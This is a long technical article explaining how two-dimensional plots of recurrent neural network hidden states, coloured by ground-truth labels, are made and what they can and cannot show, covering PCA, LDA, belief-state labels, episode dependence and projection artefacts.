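# Two-Dimensional Plots of Recurrent Hidden States Coloured by Ground-Truth Labels: How They Work and What They Can Show

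## What a labelled plot of hidden states is and what it is used to argue

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. A labelled plot of hidden states is a scatter plot in which each point represents one of these vectors, reduced from tens or hundreds of numbers to two. The point's colour shows a fact about the task that the researcher knows independently of the network, such as which rule generated the sequence, which room of a game the player stood in, or which answer was correct. When the colours fall into separate patches, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned the structure of the task. Cognitive scientists, computer scientists and neuroscientists have argued this way since around 1990, at first using trees of clusters and soon after using scatter plots. The conclusion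 combines several claims that need different evidence.

### The network and its hidden state

The simplest recurrent network, often called an Elman network, computes its hidden state by the rule

h_t = g(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)

Here x_t is the input at time t and h_(t-1) is the previous hidden state. Training sets the weights in the matrices W and U and the offsets in the vector b. The nonlinear function g, often the hyperbolic tangent, acts on each entry of the sum separately. W determines how new input affects the hidden state, and U determines how much of the previous hidden state is kept and in what form. An output layer, often a single matrix, then turns h_t into a prediction or an action.

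Every earlier input can affect h_t, because h_t depends on h_(t-1), which depends on h_(t-2), and so on. The output layer has no other access to the past, so h_t must contain anything the network needs from earlier steps, which is why people examine it. A network with 64 hidden units has a 64-dimensional latent space, which nobody can look at directly.

Elman networks are hard to train on long sequences, and most later work uses one of two gated designs. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a separate cell memory and three gates. *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) explains that these gates control how much the network forgets, writes to memory and passes on to the output. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate memory, but uses an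 update gate to set how much the hidden state changes and a reset gate to discard past information.

### Four steps from network to picture

1. Run the network. The researcher freezes the weights and feeds in a set of sequences, or lets an agent play a set of episodes.
2. Record the hidden states. Each chosen time step yields one vector, which the researcher stores together with a ground-truth label from the simulator or data generator.
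3. Project the vectors into two dimensions, by a linear method such as principal component analysis (PCA) or linear discriminant analysis (LDA), or by a neighbour embedding such as t-SNE or UMAP.
4. Colour each point by its label.

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, describe this procedure in unusual detail for a network that plays Atari games. They recorded 120,000 game states as vectors of 512 numbers, reduced each vector to 50 numbers with PCA, and ran t-SNE on the result. They then coloured the map by features taken from the game emulator, such as the player's position or the number of lives left. Their network was feed-forward, with no hidden state carried over time, but the steps are the same for a recurrent one.

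PCA, t-SNE and UMAP in their usual form place the points without using the labels, so a match between patches and colours is not built into the method. LDA uses the labels to choose a view that separates the classes, so some separation is expected.

### From cluster trees to maps of game play

The argument predates these scatter plots. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a network with 150 hidden units to predict the next word in a stream of two- and three-word sentences. Each of the 29 words was represented by an arbitrary code that contained no information about its grammar. After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the sentences through the network again, averaged the hidden states for each word, and used a clustering program to arrange the 29 averages in a tree. Verbs were on one large branch and nouns on another, with animate nouns separated from inanimate ones. Elman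 concluded that the network had discovered these categories.

A footnote in the same paper includes Tony Plate's warning that averaging over contexts could produce such a tree without any learning, because words of one category follow similar words. Elman also clustered the individual vectors and found no occurrence of a word on another word's branch. This addresses the concern about averaging but is weaker as evidence of learning, because the current word enters the hidden state directly through W and would group its own occurrences even without learning.

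Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had a firmer ground truth because they generated their strings from a small finite-state grammar, a diagram of nodes joined by lettered arrows. They trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter. The trained network classified 70,000 random strings as grammatical or ungrammatical without a mistake. Its hidden states grouped by node of the grammar, regardless of which letter the network had just received.

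In 1991 Elman used plots instead of trees, applying PCA to the 70 hidden units of a network trained on sentences with relative clauses. In "boy who boys chase chases boy", the network has to retain whether the first noun is singular or plural to get the main verb right. Elman compared the path of the hidden state through this sentence with its path through the plural version. Along the second principal component, the two paths stayed apart until the main verb and then met. To show how verbs differ in the objects they take, Elman plotted paths on the first and third components. This choice left out the second component, so readers could not see the difference in number along it.

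If clusters correspond to the states of an automaton, it should be possible to extract the automaton. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992) did this in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, and Omlin and Giles (1996) describe the procedure in detail in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*. It divides the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals, treats every resulting box that the network visits as a candidate state, follows the transitions for each input symbol, and reduces the result to the smallest equivalent machine. Omlin and Giles show the hidden states of a four-unit network, trained to reject strings with three zeros in a row, in six two-dimensional plots, one for each pair of units. The clusters are clearly visible, and Omlin and Giles hypothesise that they are the automaton's states.

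Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, plotted two hidden units against each other at successive points in training and saw clusters form. The longest training string had 15 symbols, and when they tested the same network on strings of up to 50, the clusters merged. With long enough strings, this happened in 14 of their 15 networks. Thirty years later, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, called the underlying assumption the "clustering hypothesis". They observed that hardly anyone had examined it thoroughly on modern architectures, although Kolen had criticised it in the 1990s.

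The plot's present look comes from applying t-SNE to game-playing networks. Mnih and colleagues did this in 2015, and by 2018 *An Atari Model Zoo* described such plots as common in reinforcement learning papers. The best-known recurrent case is an agent trained to play Capture the Flag in a first-person video game. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) shows a t-SNE map of the agent's internal states, coloured by combinations of facts such as the status of the flags and the type of room. Points of the same colour form clusters.

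Besides the map, the paper takes 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as "Do I have the flag?", and fits a logistic regression to predict each one from the agent's internal state. It calls a successful prediction "knowledge" of the fact. Predictions of whether both flags had been dropped away from base scored 91 per cent, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 70 per cent for an agent trained by plain self-play.

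### The plot in 2026

The practice is still routine. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, lists visual analysis of latent spaces among the established ways to explain an agent's policy.

In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) attached a feed-forward module, modelled on the cerebellum, to an Elman-type network. One of their tasks was to report whether the latest bit in a sequence matched the bit a fixed number of steps earlier. A t-SNE plot of the hidden states, coloured by output class, shows separate clusters. When the researchers silenced the module, the colours mixed and accuracy on this task fell by 37 percentage points on average. Retraining the output layer did not restore the accuracy. Voce and colleagues conclude that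 the module shapes the hidden states to separate the classes, and they also measured the separation with a linear decoder. The separation is expected, because the network's output is a linear function of its hidden state. If the network answers correctly, a flat boundary must separate its hidden states by answer at the moment of answering. With output class as the label, the plot therefore mostly illustrates the accuracy figures.

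In meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent has to work out from recent experience which of many related tasks it faces, papers often rely more on the plot as evidence. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models* (2026) shows tight t-SNE clusters, one per task, for its own method and overlapping ones for competing methods, and cites this as support for a theoretical analysis of what the model extracts. The model is a transformer, but papers on recurrent agents make the same kind of argument. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that such plots are qualitative and sensitive to their settings, and replaces them with numerical measures of how well the latent dimensions align with the factors that distinguish the tasks.

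### Five claims

Authors use a separated plot to support any of these:

1. The classes look apart in the plot.
2. The classes are apart in the latent space, so that the near neighbours of a hidden state share its label.
3. A probe, meaning a simple classifier, can read the label from the hidden state, including hidden states outside the set used to fit it.
4. Training produced the separation.
5. The network uses it: its outputs would change if the difference between the classes disappeared.

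A toy task shows how each claim can be true while the next is false. The network receives a cue, A or B, then a delay filled with irrelevant inputs, then a signal to report the cue. The researcher records the hidden states at the end of the delay and colours them by cue.

Suppose the network has 64 hidden units and has completely forgotten the cue, and the researcher records 40 trials. Because there are fewer points than dimensions, unless the points are arranged in an unusual way, some direction sends all the A points to one value and all the B points to another, whatever the labels mean. A projection chosen using the labels, as in LDA, can find that direction. The plot then shows two clean groups (claim 1), even though an A state's neighbours in the latent space are as likely to be B as A (claim 2 fails). If the researcher projected 40 new trials the same way, the A and B points would be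 mixed together. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), on language models that carry out reasoning steps as vectors instead of text, sensibly uses projections only for display and computes every metric on the original vectors.

Suppose the cue c is +1 or -1, the delay contains one distracting input d, also +1 or -1, and two hidden units end the delay at the values d and c times d. The network has stored the distractor and whether the cue matched it. The hidden states form four tight groups at the corners of a square, with the A states at two opposite corners. Every state's neighbours share its colour, so claim 2 holds. But no straight line separates the A corners from the B corners, so a linear probe classifies at most three corners correctly. A network with enough units can still recover the cue at the next step, because g is nonlinear.

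A probe can also succeed where the plot shows only mixed colours, because, as Muškardin and colleagues point out, linear separability does not imply well-defined clusters. This can happen when the cue shifts the hidden state slightly in one direction while irrelevant inputs scatter it widely in all the others. A mixed plot is therefore poor evidence that the hidden state lacks the information.

For claim 4, we can reduce the network to one hidden unit and leave out g and b. If the recurrent weight is u, then after k steps of delay the unit holds u^k times the cue, plus noise from the irrelevant inputs. A random starting weight of 0.9 leaves 0.35 of the cue after ten steps. With noise of about 0.02, a probe can read the cue almost perfectly from this untrained network. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues likewise found that, before the first training step, their network's hidden states already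 clustered by letter and, within each letter, by the letters that had come before.

If the delay is 100 steps, the untrained echo shrinks to 0.00003, far below the noise. Training has to push u close to 1 to keep the colours apart, so claim 4 now holds. But if the researcher records the hidden states a few steps after the network has given its answer, the unit still holds the cue and the colours still separate, although no later output depends on the cue. Real networks differ in whether they keep information they no longer need. Elman's network lost the trace of the noun's number once the main verb had appeared. In one of the networks of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, hidden states stayed grouped by the path taken through the grammar even at the last letter, where the only prediction left was the end of the string. The logistic regression on the Capture the Flag agent does not settle claim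 5 either, because a regression on stored states cannot show whether the agent's choices depend on the fact the regression recovers. Testing that requires altering the hidden state and checking whether the behaviour changes.

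## Collecting hidden states and attaching labels

Before making a labelled plot, researchers must choose which vector to record, at which time steps and on which sequences, and what to use as the label. Papers tend to report these choices in a line or two, but any one of them can change whether the labels look separated or mixed in the plot.

### Which vector to record

An Elman network or a GRU with a single layer carries one vector forward, so there is little to decide. An LSTM carries two, the cell state c_t and the output vector h_t:

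c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t

h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)

The asterisk denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget, input and output gates f_t, i_t and o_t contain numbers between 0 and 1, and g_t is the new content. In most software, "hidden state" refers only to h_t, and a researcher who plots only h_t can miss much of what the network has stored. Suppose one cell entry stores a cue as +2 or -2, while the output gate stays at 0.01 because no answer is due yet. The matching entry of h_t is then about +0.01 or -0.01, and variation in the other entries can easily hide this difference. When the gate opens to 1, the entry jumps to +0.96 or -0.96. In plots of h_t, the network would seem to identify the cue only at the end, though the cell held it throughout.

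Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, join h_t and the cell state into one vector, as do Muškardin and colleagues. The entries of h_t lie between -1 and 1, while those of the cell state can grow much larger, so distances between joined vectors may mostly reflect the cell state unless the researcher rescales the entries. *State-Space Constraints Can Improve the Generalisation of the Differentiable Neural Computer* (2021) plots the cell state alone. It compares several versions of a network with an external memory, some of which apply a tanh to the cell state, and it plots the values from before the tanh so that the versions are comparable.

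Many agents have further layers between the recurrent layer and the action, so which layer to plot depends on the claim. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, trained agents in which a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a bottleneck of 4 to 16 numbers, which feeds the part that picks actions. They plotted both layers, which differed in how closely they matched the beliefs of an ideal agent. Everything that affects the current action has to pass through the bottleneck, so a fact missing there plays no part in the decision. The recurrent layer may still hold that fact for use at a later step.

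### Which time steps

Horoi, Lajoie and Wolf (2019), in *Internal representation dynamics and geometry in recurrent neural networks*, trained a plain recurrent network with 200 tanh units on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network receives one row of pixels per step. After the 28th row, a linear output layer classifies the digit, and it is correct for just over 93 per cent of the test images. Horoi and colleagues applied t-SNE to the hidden states at several steps and coloured the points by digit.

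At step 4 the plot has three clusters: one of 6s, one of 6s and 2s, and one of the remaining images. In later plots the digits separate more precisely, and the early cluster of 6s stays together. Horoi and colleagues take this as a sign that the network recognises some 6s almost at once. But the clusters at step 4 may reflect little more than which images contain ink by the fourth row and which are still blank. The makers of MNIST centred each digit by its centre of mass, and a 6 has most of its ink near the bottom, so its top stroke sits higher in the frame than that of most digits.

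In the same network, hidden states can form clusters at a step without the network being able to use them to classify the digit at that step. In one experiment, the researchers stopped the sequence after the first few rows and took the network's output. In another, they replaced the missing rows with blank ones, so that the network still ran for 28 steps. Accuracy was far higher with the blank rows, however many real rows the network had processed. When they added blank rows after a complete image, accuracy immediately dropped sharply, then rose and fell in a recurring pattern over as many as 500 extra rows. The output layer appears to rely on where the clusters lie at step 28. A plot from step 15 can show that the hidden state contains information about the digit, but it provides little evidence of how well the network could classify the digit at that step.

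Hidden states from late steps can also mislead. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes a network that was trained on stretches of only 256 steps and then reads MNIST images one pixel at a time, over 784 steps. A linear probe applied at each step can predict the digit from the network's memory, but its accuracy falls after a certain point, which the paper attributes to the short training stretches. A plot made only at the last pixel would understate what the network had extracted at earlier steps.

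Some researchers plot all time steps together instead of choosing one. Differences between steps can then obscure differences between classes. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* shows all the reasoning steps of a language model called COCONUT in one t-SNE map. The vectors of the last step form a clearly separate cluster, but correct and incorrect answers are hard to tell apart.

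*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) gives figures for this effect in a Continuous Thought Machine, a network that processes the same image for 50 internal steps. At each step, the network's state moves towards a target that also moves. Hannagan split the variation in these targets, across images from 50 classes, into three parts. A time course common to all images accounts for 66 per cent, the class for 10.5 per cent and the individual image for 24 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent of the class part lies in the plane that best captures the common time course, so images of every class would appear to follow the same curve in that plane. Yet a linear probe fitted only to the network's states at the first step predicts the class with 79 per cent accuracy, where chance is 2 per cent.

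Subtracting the average over images at each step would remove the common curve but only partly solve the problem. Hannagan found that the direction in which a class departs from the curve also changes. The cosine between a class's current and final directions (1 when they agree, 0 when they are unrelated) starts near 0, stays around 0.6 from step 6 to step 16, and falls to about 0.1 near step 25. Plotting each step separately avoids the problem.

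The choice of time steps can also depend on the task. *Chameleon* (2026), a paper on memory for robots that handle objects, examines hidden states only at moments when the current camera view does not determine the correct action, such as in a shell game. If the classes separate at such a moment, the current view cannot explain the separation.

### Which sequences to feed in

A network that generates sequences can receive either the true previous item at each step or its own previous output. *Professor Forcing* (2016) shows a t-SNE plot where the hidden states from these two modes occupy distinct regions at step 500. A plot made with true sequences therefore may not describe the network when it runs on its own. Sequence length also matters, as Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found in the 1990s when they saw clusters merge on strings longer than those used in training.

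With an agent, the sequences also depend on who chooses the actions. Mikulik and colleagues let the trained agent act, whereas Kuo and colleagues let the ideal agent act and fed the resulting experience to the trained agent. The two procedures sample different parts of the latent space, which may create or hide clusters.

### Running the true machine in parallel

When the task comes from a known automaton, the label for each hidden state is the automaton's state after the same input. Muškardin and colleagues write the procedure out as an algorithm:

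1. Put the automaton in its start state q_0 and the network in its initial hidden state h_0, and store the pair (h_0, q_0).
2. Read the next symbol. Move the automaton along the arrow for that symbol, and update the network with the same symbol in encoded form.
3. Store the new pair (h, q), and return to step 2 until the sequence ends.
4. Reset both machines and start the next sequence.

The order of these operations matters. For example, an automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd starts in the even state and, on the string 1011, moves through odd, odd, even and odd. If an indexing mistake pairs each hidden state with the automaton state from one step earlier, and the symbols are fair coin flips, the labels are correct only half the time. A network whose hidden state encoded only the parity would then produce two clusters, each with both colours in equal parts,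 and would appear to have learned nothing.

The automaton should be the smallest one that fits the language, as in the study by Muškardin and colleagues. A larger one contains duplicate states that behave identically on all future input, so a network need not separate them. It does no harm if a network forms several clusters for one state. When the researchers set a network's weights by hand to imitate an automaton, it formed a cluster for each combination of state and input symbol, so several clusters shared one colour but the states remained separate.

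For an agent in a simulator, the labels come from the simulator instead of the automaton. The agent's hidden state h_t incorporates the latest observation o_t and the action a_(t-1) that led to it, so the matching label is the simulator's state at time t, before the agent's next action changes it.

### When the true state is the wrong label

The parallel procedure assumes that the input determines the true state. In a partly observed task it does not, and even a perfect network can only infer how likely each state is. This probability distribution is the belief state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule updates the belief b as follows:

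b'(s') = O(o | s') × Σ_s T(s' | s, a) b(s) / Z

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s', O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and Z makes the new beliefs add up to 1. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, point out that this update closely resembles a recurrent network. Both compute a new summary from the old summary, the last action and the new observation. The belief is also a sufficient summary, meaning that an agent that knows it can't make better decisions by also using the rest of the history.

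The Tiger task, which Kaelbling et al. (1998) use in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, illustrates how this affects the plot. MIT's lecture slides *Probabilistic discrete partially observable domains* (2023) give the rules. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. The tiger does not move until the agent opens a door.

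Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. The two doors were equally likely, so the belief in "left" is now 0.85. After a second signal from the left it is

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 / 0.745 = 0.97

If the second signal comes from the right instead, both doors have the weight 0.85 × 0.15 and the belief returns to 0.5. The belief depends only on d, the number of extra signals from the leading side, and the belief in that side is 0.85^d / (0.85^d + 0.15^d). Kaelbling et al. found that the best plan is to keep listening until one side leads by two. An ideal agent that starts from 0.5 therefore has only five possible beliefs: 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97.

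The hidden states of a network that encodes this belief exactly and nothing else would fall into five tight groups. If a researcher colours them by the tiger's true location, red for left and blue for right, the middle group will be half red and half blue. The next group towards "left" will be 85 per cent red, and even the outermost group on that side will be 3 per cent blue.

The plan also fixes how often each group occurs. Two successive signals agree with probability 0.745, so the agent needs 1.34 pairs of signals on average. If the researcher records the hidden state before the first signal and after every signal, the shares are:

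| Lead of one side | Belief in that side | Share of hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 27% |

Weighting the beliefs by these shares gives 75.5 per cent. No probe, linear or nonlinear, can be expected to identify the tiger's location more often than that, because the signals don't contain enough information. Fully separated colours in a plot would be a reason to look for a mistake, such as recording hidden states after the door had opened and the reward had revealed the tiger's location. Less accurate signals increase the overlap. Kaelbling et al. report that at an accuracy of 0.65 the agent has to wait for a lead of five. By the same formula, it then opens the door with a belief of 0.96, after passing through many less certain beliefs.

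The better label here is the belief itself. The researcher computes it by running Bayes' rule alongside the network, as with the automaton, and colours each point on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Mikulik and colleagues stress that comparing a trained agent with an ideal one makes sense only if both receive exactly the same history, so in their gambling tasks they recorded the trained agent's actions and rewards and fed them to the ideal agent. For tasks with continuous states, where the exact update is intractable, Lambrechts and colleagues approximate the belief with a set of sampled states.

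Counting signals gives the correct belief only if the tiger stays behind the same door. Kuo and colleagues also use a version where the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step. With signals of 85 per cent accuracy, a belief of 0.85 would fall to 0.78 before the next signal, and a contrary signal would then bring it to 0.38. Recent signals outweigh older ones, so a label based on the simple count would be wrong.

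Even the belief can contain more information than a network needs to perform well. As Lambrechts and colleagues trained their networks, the statistical dependence between hidden states and beliefs grew for variables that matter for reward and shrank for other variables. If the colours for a variable are mixed in the plot, that variable may be irrelevant to the task.

The same reasoning applies to plots coloured by task in meta-reinforcement learning. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, treat the current task's identity as a part of the state that the agent cannot see. Their simplest experiment has two tasks, each with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. An ideal agent's hidden states cannot differ by task before the first pull, but after one pull the agent can be certain which task it is in, so the colours can separate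 completely. An agent that infers the task slowly can still produce tight clusters in a plot of late steps, and overlap at early steps may be unavoidable.

### Ten thousand points from twenty episodes

Twenty episodes of 500 steps each yield 10,000 points. If the label stays fixed throughout an episode, as a task's identity or a maze's layout often does, the researcher has only 20 independent cases, however dense the plot looks.

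Suppose the hidden states contain no information about the label but differ between episodes for some other reason, such as a random starting position that the network retains. Each episode then forms its own cluster, and each cluster has a single colour because the label cannot change within an episode. Each cluster would still have a single colour if the researcher assigned colours to episodes at random. When there are only a few large clusters, readers can easily see a pattern in a chance arrangement of colours.

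Probes are open to the same error. If a researcher splits the 10,000 points at random into a training half and a test half, nearly every test point will be surrounded by training points from its own episode. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point will then score close to 100 per cent. If the researcher puts each whole episode in one half or the other, the same classifier will score about 50 per cent on average with two equally common labels. A linear probe does no better on new episodes, though it can classify the training episodes perfectly. This is because 20 tight clusters behave like 20 points, and in a 64-dimensional latent space a flat boundary can nearly always separate so few points by label, as with the 40 trials of the forgotten cue.

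Survey statisticians have a formula for the general problem. With n points in groups of m, the effective number of independent points is roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (m - 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. It strictly concerns the precision of an average, but it gives a sense of scale. For 10,000 points in episodes of 500, a ρ of 0.1 leaves about 196 effective points and a ρ of 0.5 leaves 40. At a ρ of 1 there are 20.

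*Chameleon* trains and tests its probes on separate episodes, which is the safer practice. This leaves only 30 decision moments in the shell game's test set, and some of them may come from the same episode. With three equally likely answers, the accuracy of guessing on 30 independent cases has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a modest lead over chance would mean little.

The independent unit can be larger than an episode. The agents that Alver and Precup examine keep their hidden state across several episodes with the same task, so the whole series counts as one case. In automaton studies, the sequences overlap. A deterministic network produces identical hidden states for two strings until their first differing symbol, so a random split can put the same vector on both sides.

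A second plot, coloured by episode number, is easy to make and shows whether the clusters merely correspond to episodes. Recording one hidden state from each of many episodes removes most of the dependence between the plotted states. If that is impractical, the researcher can shuffle the labels between whole episodes and check whether the hidden states separate better by the real labels than by the shuffled ones.

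## Linear projections: principal components and discriminant analysis

A linear projection turns each stored hidden state into two plot coordinates, each a fixed weighted sum of the state's entries. PCA uses the weights that keep the most variance, while LDA uses those that best separate the labelled classes. A PCA plot can therefore fail to show a label that the network has encoded, and an LDA plot can show a clean separation by a label that the network never encoded.

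### How PCA chooses the plane

Suppose the researcher has recorded n hidden states, h_1 to h_n, each with D entries. PCA first centres them by subtracting their mean m:

x_i = h_i - m

It then forms the covariance matrix, which has D rows and D columns:

C = (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_i^T

The diagonal of C contains the variance of each hidden unit, and the other entries describe how pairs of units vary together. Along any direction w of length 1, the variance of the hidden states is w^T C w. Maximising this quantity leads to the eigenvector equation

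C w = λ w

where λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance along w. The first principal component v_1 is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second, v_2, has the largest variance among all directions at right angles to v_1. The plot places each hidden state at (v_1 · x_i, v_2 · x_i), and the share of variance it keeps is

(λ_1 + λ_2) / (λ_1 + λ_2 + ... + λ_D)

By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of x_i is the squared length of its projection onto the plane plus its squared distance from the plane. Since the length of x_i is fixed, the plane that keeps the most variance also has the smallest total squared distance to the points. Course notes from SOCR, a statistics teaching resource at the University of Michigan, derive PCA both by maximizing variance and by minimizing this distance.

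### What the plot preserves

A linear projection maps a straight line to a straight line or a point, and the mean of a class to the mean of its plotted points. In a PCA plot, distances can shrink but never grow, so a gap between two colours is at least as wide in the latent space. If a line separates the colours in the plot, a flat boundary separates the same hidden states in the latent space. *PCA-Plus*, a paper on PCA for biological data, contrasts PCA with t-SNE and UMAP, which do not preserve such relationships.

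The axes also have a fixed meaning. Once the researcher has m, v_1 and v_2, the same formula places any further hidden state from that network, so two conditions can share one plot. *Intrinsic timing, not temporal prediction, underlies ramping dynamics*, a study of neurons in visual and parietal cortex, averaged the activity over trials in each condition, fitted one PCA to the joined averages and projected each condition onto the shared axes. Averaging removes the scatter between trials, so two average paths can look well separated even if the individual trials overlap.

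Axes from separate fits are not comparable. If v_1 is an eigenvector then so is -v_1, so one plot may be a mirror image of another, and components with similar variances may swap places. Two networks trained from different random initial weights have no common axes, because unit 5 in one has no counterpart in the other.

### How PCA loses a label

Take a network with three hidden units whose state is

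h = (3u, 3v, 0.5z)

where u, v and z are independent and each equals +1 or -1 with equal probability. The covariance matrix has 9, 9 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first two components span the plane of the first two units and keep 18 / 18.25 = 98.6 per cent of the variance. The plot shows four spots, at (3, 3), (3, -3), (-3, 3) and (-3, -3). If the researcher colours the points by z, every spot contains both colours in equal parts. A reader who sees four tidy clusters and a figure of 98.6 per cent might well conclude that the network has not stored z, yet the sign of the third unit gives z without error.

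Two hidden states that differ only in z fall on the same spot in the plot but lie a distance of 1 apart in the latent space. Overlap in the plot therefore does not imply overlap in the latent space. An output layer that multiplies the third unit by 20 would get +10 for one state and -10 for the other, which is more than enough to distinguish them.

Paths can also cross in the plot without meeting in the full state space. If a network has no internal noise and receives a constant input, two paths that met would coincide from then on, so paths that cross and then separate in the plot must differ in a dimension it leaves out. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish the number of variables needed to describe a set of states from the number of linear dimensions the set occupies. In recordings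 from mice, the activity of the cells that track head direction forms a ring, which one angle describes. But the ring is twisted and extends well beyond a plane, so a flat view can place unrelated directions on top of each other.

The share of variance kept also depends on how the hidden units are scaled. If all three are rescaled to a variance of 1, any two components keep 67 per cent and no plane is better than another, so chance correlations in the sample determine what the plot shows. Rescaling can still make sense for an LSTM's joined cell state and output. PCA is also sensitive to outliers. If the three-unit network had a fourth unit that was 0 in 99 per cent of states and 40 in the rest, that unit's variance would be 0.01 × 0.99 × 1600 = 15.8. It would dominate the first axis, and the plot would lose half of the u and v pattern.

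Principal component plots of trained networks can hide labels in the same way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feed-forward network that learned to output two yes-or-no features of its input, an easy one that is a linear function of the input and a hard one that is strongly nonlinear. Its outputs for both were perfectly accurate on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. The leading components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one, though the network used a linear readout of this layer for both.

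This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear feature can also be computed in several non-equivalent ways, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. In the original experiments, reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a feature's position in the input also affected its share of the variance.

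A principal component that explains little of the variance can still be important to the network's performance. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent agents to stop at a reward zone on a track. The first two components formed a loop that followed the agent's location, but holding the sixth constant, which explained only 4.1 per cent of the variance, reduced performance on trials without a cue by 93 per cent.

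Researchers who know what dominates the variance can sometimes remove it. *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) plots a network's responses to the spoken digits "six" and "eight" on components two to four, because the first component captured what the two digits had in common. Leaving out a component is reasonable when the paper explains why, as this one does. It is a problem when researchers try many pairs of components and publish the one that best separates the colours. A 64-unit network has 2,016 pairs, and choosing among them by eye uses the labels just as LDA does.

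### Arcs and oscillations in time series

PCA treats the hidden states as an unordered set, but successive states of a recurrent network usually resemble each other. This alone can produce regular curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what happens to a random walk, where each position equals the previous one plus an independent random step. They were interested in how a network's weights move during training, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of vectors. For a long walk of n steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps, the coordinate on component k at time t is proportional to

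cos(π k t / n)

and component k holds a share of 6 / (π² k²) of the variance. That is 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second, so a two-dimensional plot keeps about three-quarters of the variance of a process that has no structure beyond its own continuity.

With θ = πt/n and the first coordinate scaled to an amplitude of 1, the first two coordinates are cos θ and half of cos 2θ. The double-angle identity turns the second into cos² θ - 1/2, which is the square of the first minus a constant, so the walk traces a parabola. The first component orders the states from early to late, and the second contrasts the middle of the recording with its two ends. Other pairs of components give other smooth figures, known as Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to the predicted curves. With only 1,000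 dimensions, the curves were noisier but still recognisable.

Colouring the walk by phase, with one colour for each third of the episode, gives three clean stretches of colour along an arc. The first third runs from 1 to 0.5 on the horizontal axis, the middle third from 0.5 to -0.5, and the last third from -0.5 to -1. Any label that advances steadily with time, such as progress through a maze, would look just as orderly, so the plot does not show that the network represents the phases of the task. Averaging over episodes does not remove the effect, because an average of independent random walks is itself a random walk with smaller steps.

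Most recurrent networks forget, so a pure random walk is an extreme case. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a walk with a pull towards the centre:

x_t = (1 - α) x_(t-1) + noise

This is the one-unit network that held a cue through a delay, repeated across many dimensions, with recurrent weight u = 1 - α. It behaves like a free random walk for roughly 1 / (α(2 - α)) steps, which is about 5 steps for u = 0.9 and about 500 for u = 0.999. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the arcs were almost perfect at α = 0.0001 and unrecognisable at α = 0.1. The networks that hold information longest are therefore the most likely to produce arcs from noise.

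Oscillating components do not require randomness. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) showed that they also appear when signals are merely smooth, or are shifted copies of one another. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on that paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that very different datasets can have the same principal components. PCA uses only the mean and the covariance, so it gives the same axes for a single cloud, several clusters, or points arranged in the shape of a dinosaur, provided their covariances are the same.

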